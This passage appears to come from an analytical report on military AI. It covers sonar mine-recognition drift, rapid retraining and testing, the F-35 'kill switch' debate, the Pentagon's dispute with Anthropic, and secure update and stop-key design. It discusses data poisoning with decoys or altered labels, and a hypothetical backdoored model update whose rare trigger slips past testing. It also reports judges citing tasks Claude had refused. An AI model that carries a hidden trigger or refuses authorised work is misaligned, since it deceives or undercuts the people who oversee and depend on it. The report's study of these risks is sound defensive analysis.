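A mine-hunting drone typically sends out pulses of sound and builds an image from the echoes. A mine appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound cannot reach. This pattern stands out on flat sand, but boulders and sand ripples also produce bright patches and shadows, and marine growth can hide a mine completely.

Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) report in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* that recognition software degrades rapidly on such seabeds. Most of these researchers work for SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that develops recognition models for the Navy. One reason, according to Navy SBIR's call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, is that developers built the existing software for uniform seabeds with little marine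 life.

Detection depends on the sonar as well as the seabed. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the same object can look very different at another frequency, from another angle or half buried in mud, and that two different objects can look almost identical. It describes a "cliff-like performance drop" when models are used on data from new regions, frequencies or viewing angles.

More varied training data would help, but it is slow to collect. Synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many pulses into one sharp image, works only if the vehicle moves slowly and very steadily, and a day at sea often yields a few dozen usable images. Zhang's public collection has more than 10,000 images, while the earlier collections Zhang lists have between 129 and 611.

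### Tanks in the snow

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone video and other imagery, provides a rare public figure for how much accuracy a system can lose when conditions change. Its first product went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week after combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

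Later figures were lower. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. The images and the task were different from those in 2017, so the figures don't show that Maven had got worse. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2024, but nobody seems to have published a newer comparison. The figures are therefore better evidence that snow reduces accuracy than of how accurate Maven is today.

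An average can hide a loss like this. If a test set contains nine clear images for every snowy one, and the software scores 60% on the clear images and 30% on the snowy ones, its overall score is 57%. A tester who sees only that number would hardly worry, but a unit fighting in snow would have software that is wrong 70% of the time. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) therefore sort underwater photographs by measurable conditions such as visibility and lighting before they score a detector, which revealed previously hidden failures.

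### From six months to six days

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, started Project AMMO with the Navy in 2022. Until then, the Navy could update the recognition software only when a drone came in for hardware maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026). Domino is one of five companies that DIU hired to build tools for tracking, changing and reinstalling the recognition models. Other organizations, including SeeByte, Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, develop the models, ExecutiveBiz reported.

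Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying a model used to take six months and now took less than a week. His figures agree with the 97% cut in update time that ExecutiveBiz reported from an exercise in autumn 2023, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* makes a larger claim, that retraining fell from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. In June 2024, the company had announced only that retraining went from months to weeks (Domino Data Lab (2024)). The process may have become faster since then, or the two figures may measure different things. It is also unclear whether the two six-day steps overlap. If they don't, a full update takes 12 days.

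A named defence official vouches for the cut from six months to days, but there seems to be no independent measurement of it. There is even less evidence about accuracy. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. These figures do not measure how many mines the drones missed.

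The terms of a 2026 contest for new mine-hunting machines give some idea of what the Navy would accept. The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* calls for a classification rate of preferably at least 60% on mines lying on the seabed, with a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. If the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the machine classifies as mines, a machine that just met both figures would find six mines and raise 80 false alarms in an area with 10 mines and 200 harmless objects. Machines that go on to destroy mines must reject 95% of harmless objects, which would cut the false alarms to ten, and a person must authorise each engagement.

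In late April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role in AMMO. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said in Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". This is a supplier's forecast, not a result observed in the strait. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment.

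The approach is spreading beyond mines. At the RIMPAC exercise in summer 2026, Lockheed Martin and the Navy demonstrated a submarine-hunting sonar system that can be retrained quickly, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). In October, Applied Intuition announced a contract to put recognition software on five destroyers, which will send useful video clips ashore and receive retrained models while at sea (The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*).

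### One round of retraining

A full round of updating has nine steps:

1. The drone collects sonar images and stores them with the place, depth and sonar settings.
2. Experts label the images by marking each mine and each harmless object.
3. Analysts check whether the new images, or the software's results on them, differ from what the developers expected.
4. Developers retrain the model on a mixture of new and old images.
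5. Testers run the new model on images that the developers have never seen.
6. Somebody with the authority to refuse approves it.
7. Technicians convert the model to run on the drone's small computer and send it over, and the drone checks that the file is genuine.
8. Operators monitor its results on real missions.
9. If the results are bad, they roll back to the previous version.

De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* that an experienced operator needs about ten seconds to label a sonar image. At that speed, one person could label 10,000 images in about 28 hours. But experts are scarce, and beginners easily misread sonar. For underwater photographs, which are much quicker to collect than sonar images, labelling is the bottleneck, according to *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a paper on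 recognising marine species. One tool for coral surveys needs several thousand labelled points from every new site.

Installing an updated model used to require lifting the drone out of the water. The Navy can now send the update when the drone surfaces, but it cannot reach a submerged drone by radio, so a bad update may stay in use until the mission ends. Keeping the previous version on board makes rollback quick. However, if the Navy issued the update because of a new type of mine, the drone will still be unable to recognise that mine after the rollback.

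### Noticing a decline without the right answers

Drift is hard to detect because the Navy doesn't find out after every mission which objects were mines. Divers or a second vehicle can inspect the objects that the software flagged, but that may take weeks. Nobody normally inspects the places where it flagged nothing, so a missed mine may never get a label unless a ship hits it.

Analysts can instead compare the new images with the training images. A recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and similar images get similar numbers. *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, from Fiddler AI, another of the five companies, describes plotting these embeddings as points on a map, where developers can see which mission images lie away from the clusters of training images.

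De Bodinat and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number. Their software cuts each sonar image into small squares, sorts them by texture and compares the mixtures using the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much of one mixture has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Here is a simplified version with three textures in order of roughness:

| | Flat sand | Ripples | Rock |
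|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| New mission | 20% | 30% | 50% |

To get from the first row to the second, 15% of the squares move one column and 45% move two:

distance = 0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.05

A mission over the familiar sand would score close to zero. De Bodinat and colleagues used this score to choose training images, but it could also trigger an alarm.

This measure tracks changes in the mixture of seabed textures, not whether the software has become worse at finding mines. The software may work well on an unfamiliar seabed, and a new type of mine lying on familiar sand barely alters the mixture, even if the software misses that mine every time.

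Guerneve and colleagues plant simulated mines in the live sonar data to estimate what share of mines the recognition software detects. Their program estimates the shape of the seabed, inserts a computer model of a mine and calculates what the sonar would have recorded. A second network makes the result look more realistic. The program records where it put each mine, so it can count how many the software finds. If it plants 200 and the software finds 150, the detection rate on that seabed is 75%, give or take six percentage points.

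The process takes between half a second and a minute per image, so a drone can run it during a mission and go back over the areas with poor results. The results depend on the direction from which the drone passes, so a complete picture needs two passes at right angles. A larger limitation is that engineers can plant only mines they know how to model, so the test will not include an enemy's new design.

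The Navy can also check a random sample of the images that the software marked as empty. If an expert reviews 299 and finds no mine, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all the images marked empty contain one. At ten seconds an image, the review takes about 50 minutes, which seems well worth it. But in a batch of 10,000 such images, almost 100 could still contain a mine, and the expert may also overlook mines in the sample.

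### Confident mistakes

A cheaper idea is to watch the software's own confidence and investigate when it falls. Scharre's example of networks that confidently took static for animals already suggests that this is unreliable. The arithmetic inside a typical network helps explain why. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into percentages. With only two answers, mine and rock:

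confidence in "mine" = e^(mine score) ÷ (e^(mine score) + e^(rock score))

If the raw scores are 2 for mine and 0 for rock, the confidence that the object is a mine is 88%. If the drone then moves to a harder seabed, where louder echoes double the scores to 4 and 0, the confidence rises to 98%, although the object looks no more like a mine. The two percentages also have to add up to 100, so even a fish trap is scored as some mix of mine and rock.

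Confidence can mislead even when the software works exactly as it did in training. Suppose half the objects in the training images were mines, and 90% of the objects that got a score of 90% really were mines. The drone then moves to waters where only one object in 100 is a mine:

odds of a mine = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (1 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.091

The display still shows a 90% probability, but only about 8% of these objects are mines. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003, when friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

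### Forgetting the old waters

Retraining on new images can make the model worse at what it already does well, which engineers call *forgetting*. The model recognises mines on rock using some of the same numbers it used to recognise them on sand, and training changes those numbers based only on the images in the batch.

De Bodinat and colleagues tested for it with simulated sonar. They created 160 environments with different seabeds and noise levels, placed cones, cylinders and wedges in a fifth of the images, and trained a model on 49 of the easier environments. During each test mission they retrained it after every ten images, using the ten latest images either alone or together with ten old ones. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. It started at about 81:

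| Old images added to the ten latest | Change in score, one type of seabed | Change in score, several types of seabed |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −4.0 |
| Chosen at random | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| Most similar to the latest image | +6.9 | +3.8 |

When the seabed kept changing, retraining the model on only the latest images made it perform worse than not retraining it. Adding just ten randomly chosen old images was enough for retraining to improve the model, although this has been shown only in simulation and with three simple shapes.

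The experiment also updated the model during the mission, using labels from an operator. This is the fastest way to update the model, but nobody can test each version before the drone uses it. Developers can test the model in the AMMO cycle because they retrain it separately before sending it to the drone.

The Navy could also prevent forgetting by keeping a separate model for each region and loading the right one before a mission. Robinson's drones could then return from Hormuz to the Baltic with their old Baltic model. But the Navy would have to maintain and test several models, and somebody would eventually load the wrong one.

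### Poisoned training data

An enemy who knows that the Navy retrains on whatever its drones record can try to mislead them with decoys. Suppose the enemy drops 500 concrete shapes that look exactly like a new mine. Divers inspect some of them and find no explosive, so the experts label them all harmless. The next model learns to ignore that shape, and the enemy can then lay the real mines. An insider could do the same by changing labels in the database. Both attacks are forms of *data poisoning*.

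The Navy could defeat the concrete shapes by labelling objects according to their appearance rather than what divers find inside them, but the drones would raise more false alarms for as long as the shapes lay on the seabed. To guard against an insider, the Navy can record where every image and label came from, have two people label a sample independently, and limit how much of the training data comes from any one place.

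The test images need the same protection. If testers draw them from the same mission as the training images, the concrete shapes will be labelled harmless in both sets, and the model will pass by making the mistake the enemy wanted. A fast retraining cycle makes this more dangerous because people have less time to become suspicious of 500 identical new objects.

### 78,000 trials a year

As with the missile destruct systems, showing that something fails less than once in 1,000 times takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If each new model had to pass from scratch, an update every two weeks would require 77,870 trials a year:

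26 × 2,995 = 77,870

With an update every six days, it would be about 182,000.

Frequent updates also give a bad model more chances to slip through. A model that only just misses the standard still has a 5% chance of passing this test. If all 26 models in a year were like that, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74%

To bring this down to 5% for the whole year, the testers would need more than 6,200 trials per update, or about 162,000 a year. This is a worst case, because most updates should be better than that. But it means a test strict enough for one model a year is much too lenient for 26.

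Updating less often has its own cost. Suppose drift takes one percentage point a week off a model's detection rate. With an update every six months, the rate is on average 13 points below that of a fresh model. With one every two weeks, it is one point below. Even if one quick update in ten is bad and costs 20 points until the next one replaces it, the average loss is only three points:

1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3

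Fast updates with imperfect tests are therefore probably the better choice for a mine survey that sailors check afterwards. The same calculation is much less convincing for a weapon that attacks what it recognises, because a weapon with a bad model could attack buses for two weeks, and a good average over the year would not justify that.

It would be unreasonable to require 999 correct answers in 1,000 from a mine recogniser when the organisers of a contest hope for 60%. That standard makes more sense for the parts that keep a weapon from doing the worst things, such as the stop circuit and the boundary check, which do not need retraining.

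### Evidence that can carry over

Evidence about the parts that have not changed is the most valuable thing to reuse. If a new recognition model cannot affect the stop circuit, the thousands of trials of that circuit still count after the update. The engineers have to show that the circuit is separate, because a new model that needs more computing power could delay a safety check on the same processor without changing the check's code.

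Testers can test the model itself by replaying recorded images. A computer that processes ten images a second gets through 2,995 in five minutes. The difficulty is finding 2,995 images that count as separate trials, because images from one afternoon over one patch of mud are closer to a single trial repeated many times.

Replaying the same images through the old and new models also shows which mines the new model has gained and lost. Suppose the old model finds 800 of 1,000 recorded mines and the new one finds 830. The new model may have gained 60 and lost 30. If all of the losses and none of the gains were among the 100 mines on rock, its detection rate there has dropped by 30 points, which reviewers would not see if they looked only at the total.

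A fixed set of test images becomes less reliable with reuse, however. Each time developers learn their score and adjust the model, they fit it a little more closely to those images, and after 26 rounds a high score may be a poor guide to how the model performs on new ones. The testers can slow this down by keeping the images secret, reporting only whether the model passed, and adding new images from each region.

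Simulation can supply rare situations, like the planted mines, but Zhang notes that detectors trained only on simulated sonar often do poorly on real sonar. A test that uses only simulations could likewise fail to reflect performance at sea. Testers can check this by running some of the same situations at sea and comparing the scores.

A staged release gathers evidence during real missions. At first the new model runs alongside the old one without affecting the result, and experts review only the images on which the two disagree. Then a few drones switch to the new model, followed later by the whole fleet. If one drone in 20 gets the new model first, a serious flaw affects about 5% of the search. This works well for mine hunting because the images survive and people review them, whereas a strike drone whose link is jammed usually destroys the evidence along with itself. A staged release also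 takes time, and with a six-day cycle the next version would arrive before anyone had learned much about the last one.

### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets rules for the operational testing of systems that use AI. Operational tests check whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The manual calls for most of the measures above. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers. The set should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs, and should grow over time.

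Test plans have to state when and how often the developers retrain a model, and which regression tests follow. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in time and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly. They also have to try data poisoning and other attacks on the software. Under the manual, they should also consider whether compressing or converting a model for different hardware changes its performance. This matters for step 7 of the cycle, because the model on the drone may differ slightly from the one that passed the test on a large computer.

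The Department of Defense manual lets each programme manager decide what will trigger a new operational test after the system enters service, which leaves the conflict between speed and testing unresolved. One manager could require a test for every retrained model and another only for a new sensor. The Pentagon's policy directive separately requires retesting for autonomous weapons. The manual excludes reinforcement learning until methods for testing it mature, so it would not cover a planner trained by trial and error to direct a group of drones.

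The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, has since lost about half its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut down to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Testing continues, because the armed services' own test agencies carry it out. But the office reviews the plans for the most important programmes and decides whether they may depart from the manual, and it now has fewer people to do this while models change more often.

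Meanwhile, the Navy's 2026 strategy for data and AI calls speed "the decisive variable", according to MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*. The strategy's main measure is the average time from collecting data to having an effect on operations, Domino Data Lab writes. A programme could shorten that time by retraining more efficiently or by skipping a test, and the measure would not distinguish between them. Publishing each new model's detection and false-alarm rates alongside it, at least within the Navy, would show which had happened.

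## Software updates, captured weapons and the supplier's power to disable them

The companies that retrain the Navy's recognition models have some power over its drones. A supplier can change how a weapon behaves if the weapon accepts its updates, and can weaken a weapon that needs those updates by withholding them. In 2025, countries that had bought the American F-35 fighter worried that Washington could disable their jets. A year later, the Pentagon accused one of its own suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, of posing a similar risk.

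### How the F-35 depends on the United States

The F-35 has a pilot and is not an autonomous weapon, but it depends on its supplier's software much as a modern drone does. According to National Security Journal, Washington controls the jet's spare parts, a logistics network called ODIN, and *mission data files*. Maintenance crews use ODIN to track faults and order parts. A mission data file is a library of the radars, missiles and aircraft that a jet may meet in a particular region. With an outdated file, the jet may detect a new radar without identifying it.

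Much of the work on these files takes place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Programmers compile a file from intelligence about the region, test it against simulated signals and release it to the country that owns the jets. That country's ground crews then load it onto each aircraft. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, supplies less frequent upgrades to the jet's own software.

Breaking Defense reported that talk of a "kill switch" in the F-35 spread in March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. It seems to have begun as an unsubstantiated rumour on social media, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Some media reports suggested that the United States could remotely disable an entire fleet, pointing to the jet's older logistics system and its data link, according to DefenseMirror's *Pentagon Denies Existence of ‘Kill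 Switch’ in F-35 Fighter Jets* (2025). The Defense Post reported that Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German arms company Hensoldt, said the claim might be "more than just a rumor" but did not elaborate.

The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme answered on 18 March: "There is no kill switch." Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information* reports that Switzerland's defence department had already said that remote blocking "is not possible" and that the country could use the jets independently for its own defence. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* noted that Canada's prime minister and Portugal's defence minister were reconsidering the F-35 that month, but neither mentioned a kill switch.

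Nobody has published evidence of a hidden switch, and there is a good reason not to build one. The United States flies the same aircraft, and an enemy who discovered the switch might use it against American pilots. Strategic Air Command reportedly rejected destruct commands for nuclear missiles out of a similar fear. A switch fitted only to exported jets would avoid that danger, but it would put allied pilots at risk in a war fought alongside the United States.

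Buyers cannot easily check the denial for themselves. Israel is the only foreign operator allowed to test or modify the F-35 independently, according to 19FortyFive. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points out that the programme office did not mention the key data rights kept by Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney.

### What a cut-off would do

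Washington could do a great deal of damage without a switch, by ending its support. No country has yet had to operate F-35s without American help, so the timing here is an estimate:

| Time since the cut-off | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Days | The jets fly with the data and parts already on the base |
| Weeks | Mission data become outdated as the enemy moves or alters its radars, and crews without ODIN track parts by hand |
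| Months | Missing parts ground more jets, and crews strip some aircraft to keep others flying |
| A year or more | Software faults remain, and the jets cannot take new weapons that need new software |

The F-35 has little margin for a shortage of parts. GAO (2026) found that the share of time the jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, without any cut-off. Suppose a country has 40 jets, of which 44% are ready, and missing parts ground a tenth of the remaining ready jets every month:

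ready jets after m months = 40 × 0.44 × 0.9^m

The country starts with about 18 ready jets. If that number falls by 10% a month, it has 13 after three months, nine after six and five after a year. The 10% is an assumption, and a country with a large stock of parts could keep its jets ready for longer.

American support therefore works like a heartbeat signal with a timeout of weeks or months. Withdrawing it would do almost nothing to stop an attack already under way, but could prevent an ally from fighting a long war that the United States opposed. A buyer can lengthen the timeout by storing parts and training its own programmers to write mission data, if its contract allows this.

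### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

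Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits on military force, and that a supplier has no right to add its own. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on practical grounds that forces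 cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in such weapons. He added that the Pentagon was neither using them this way nor discussing it, and called the dispute needless. That lowers the immediate stakes, but "all lawful uses" would also cover any lawful use the Pentagon chose later.

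The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its Claude model or alter its behaviour during military operations. Two weeks later he told a court that such interference was "reasonably likely".

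Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that once a model is on the military's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. The model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them.

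The government did not rebut this evidence. In a second declaration on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later said the danger was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Tests could miss a poisoned model. If someone trains a model to misbehave only on inputs containing a pattern that appears in one input in a million, testers who try 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of encountering that pattern. Any supplier of a large model could hide such a flaw, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

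The Pentagon would also be at risk if it refused every new version, because an unchanged model is still subject to drift. It would have much the same problem as an F-35 owner with old mission data.

Michael also objected to a statement Anthropic's leaders reportedly made in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its usage limits. If an operation depended on that call, a delay or refusal would have the same effect as an order from the supplier to stop. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

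### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the law Hegseth had used was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She noted that many other defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so this possibility did not set Anthropic apart.

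The Pentagon had separately designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under another law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court asked both sides in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

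By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. The judges also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. A model with built-in refusals can refuse a task without any remote signal, and in a weapon this could have the same effect as a false stop order.

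The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported her view that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the majority's reasoning could extend, and asks whether a cloud company that cuts off customers who don't pay would also count as a risk.

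Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

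For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Signed updates and start-up checks

Outsiders may also try to change a weapon's software. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had taken control of American weapon systems with fairly simple tools, often without anyone noticing. In 2021 the office found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but contracts for new weapons often did not specify what security the manufacturer had to provide.

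A well-protected weapon accepts new software only after a series of checks:

1. Developers run the finished update through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint.
2. An authorised official signs the fingerprint with a private key, which never leaves a guarded device.
3. The weapon's computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it has received and checks the signature with a matching public key.
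4. It compares the version number with a counter that can only go up, and rejects anything older.
5. It stores the new software next to the old.
6. At the next start-up, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the first piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece, and so on until everything is running.
7. If all the checks succeed, the counter goes up. If any check fails, the warhead stays disarmed and the weapon returns to the previous version.

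A public key, unlike the shared secret key behind many stop orders, can check a signature but cannot create one. Someone who takes a weapon apart will therefore not find the key they need to sign a false update.

The version counter is necessary because old software still carries a genuine signature, so an enemy could otherwise reinstall a version with known flaws. Owners sometimes need to return to an older model themselves, which they can do by signing it again under a new version number. For example, if the retrained mine recogniser in version 12 performs badly at sea, the Navy can issue version 13 with the recogniser from version 11 and the security fixes from version 12.

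A signature proves only who approved an update, so a poisoned model from the legitimate supplier would pass all seven steps. The owner can guard against this by building the weapon to require two signatures, the supplier's and its own, which it adds after running its own tests. The supplier then cannot change the weapon alone. The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model served much the same purpose.

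Requiring two signatures on each update does not help if the supplier withholds updates. It would also be of little use to most F-35 buyers, because they are not allowed to test the software and so have no good basis for signing it.

### Separate keys for stopping and updating

The key that authorizes a stop order should not also authorize software updates. Soldiers near the fighting need to send a stop order within seconds, so many people have to hold the stop key, and the enemy will probably capture a radio that contains it eventually. Updates can usually wait for hours or days, so a few officials far from the front can guard the update key.

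| What happens | Stop key | Update key |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy steals it | The enemy can halt weapons | The enemy can rewrite them |
| The owner loses it | Nobody can order a stop | Nobody can install a repair |

If the same key authorized both commands and software updates, capturing one radio could be enough to rewrite the software of a whole fleet. The United States keeps similar powers separate for nuclear weapons, where permissive action links control arming but do not change the weapon's design.

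Designers also have to decide how many weapons share the secret key that authenticates stop orders. If 1,000 drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can forge stop orders for the other 999. If each drone has its own key, a key extracted from one is useless against the rest, but the operator has to send 1,000 separate orders to stop the fleet.

Signed stop orders avoid both problems, because every drone can hold the same public key and obey the same broadcast. However, a common type of signature is 64 bytes long, while the tag that a shared secret key produces can be as short as 16. Suppose interference corrupts one bit in 1,000 and the radio cannot correct errors. The chance that each arrives intact is:

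16-byte tag (128 bits): 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 88%

64-byte signature (512 bits): 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 60%

Error correction and repeated messages would narrow the gap, but under heavy jamming a longer order is still less likely to get through. A designer might reasonably use signatures for updates, which can wait for a good connection, and short tags with individual keys for stop orders.

### When the enemy captures the weapon

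Armed forces often lose drones to the enemy, and a captured drone can reveal how to defeat the others. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried an unencrypted target list.

Anti-tamper measures make it harder to get information from a captured drone. The drone can encrypt its software and target lists and store the key in a chip that erases the key when a sensor detects that the case has been opened. It can also erase the key after a long time out of contact. Once the key is erased, whoever found the drone still has the hardware but cannot read the software or target lists.

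Key erasure can interfere with the stop function. If a hard jolt in flight sets off the tamper sensor and the drone erases the key it uses to check stop orders, its operators can no longer order it to stop. The drone should therefore disarm its warhead before it erases anything. It can keep its public keys, since they are not secret.

A very sensitive tamper sensor will ruin working drones, but a less sensitive one may miss tampering by a careful technician. Even good protection mostly delays an enemy, who may eventually get past it with a laboratory and several captured drones. After losing a drone, the owner should replace every secret it shared with the rest of the fleet.

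### Code that AI writes

A supplier's model can also affect a weapon indirectly, by writing its code. The US Justice Department told the California court that the designation in that case would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of a poisoned model, which could put hidden flaws in the code it writes. One possible answer is that people can review code line by line, which they cannot do with the billions of numbers inside a model.

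Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 depend on that kind of reading. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), they treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, which would presumably include a weapon's stop function. AI-generated code must also go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and the developers remain fully accountable for it.

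Human review could become a bottleneck. If an AI system writes 5,000 lines of safety-critical code in a day and a careful engineer can check 200 lines an hour, the review takes about three working days. A hurried engineer may start to approve code without checking it properly, as a Patriot crew might accept a symbol on the screen. The simplest remedy is to keep the stop function small, so that one person can read all its code.

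The rules also require software teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. If engineers later discover that a model version tends to make a certain mistake, they can use these records to find every weapon that contains its code. Developers may put non-public code only into AI services that the Pentagon has approved, and those services must let officials audit their use, MeriTalk reported.

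### An update that removes the operator

A software update could also make a human-controlled weapon fully autonomous. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that if a weapon can find, track and prioritise targets by itself but waits for a person's approval to attack, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a new program.

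The owner can guard against accidental or unauthorized updates that let a weapon attack without human approval. The weapon could require an extra signature from a senior official on any such update. This would not restrain a government that wanted to make the change, and the weapon would look the same from outside. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and think states would reject such an inspection as too intrusive.

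They propose checking individual attacks afterwards instead. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, and who the operator and commander were. Both would carry a physical key that the weapon needs to work. A sealed device with a publicly known design would store a hash of the station's record and the time of the order to attack. Another device on the weapon would log when it fired.

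International inspectors would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. If someone later accused the state of using an autonomous weapon, the state could hand over the full record. The inspectors would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record, and check that the order came before the shot. The method could not prove that the operator had looked carefully at the target, but the recording would show how many seconds the operator had to look.

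## US and international rules on stopping and retesting autonomous weapons

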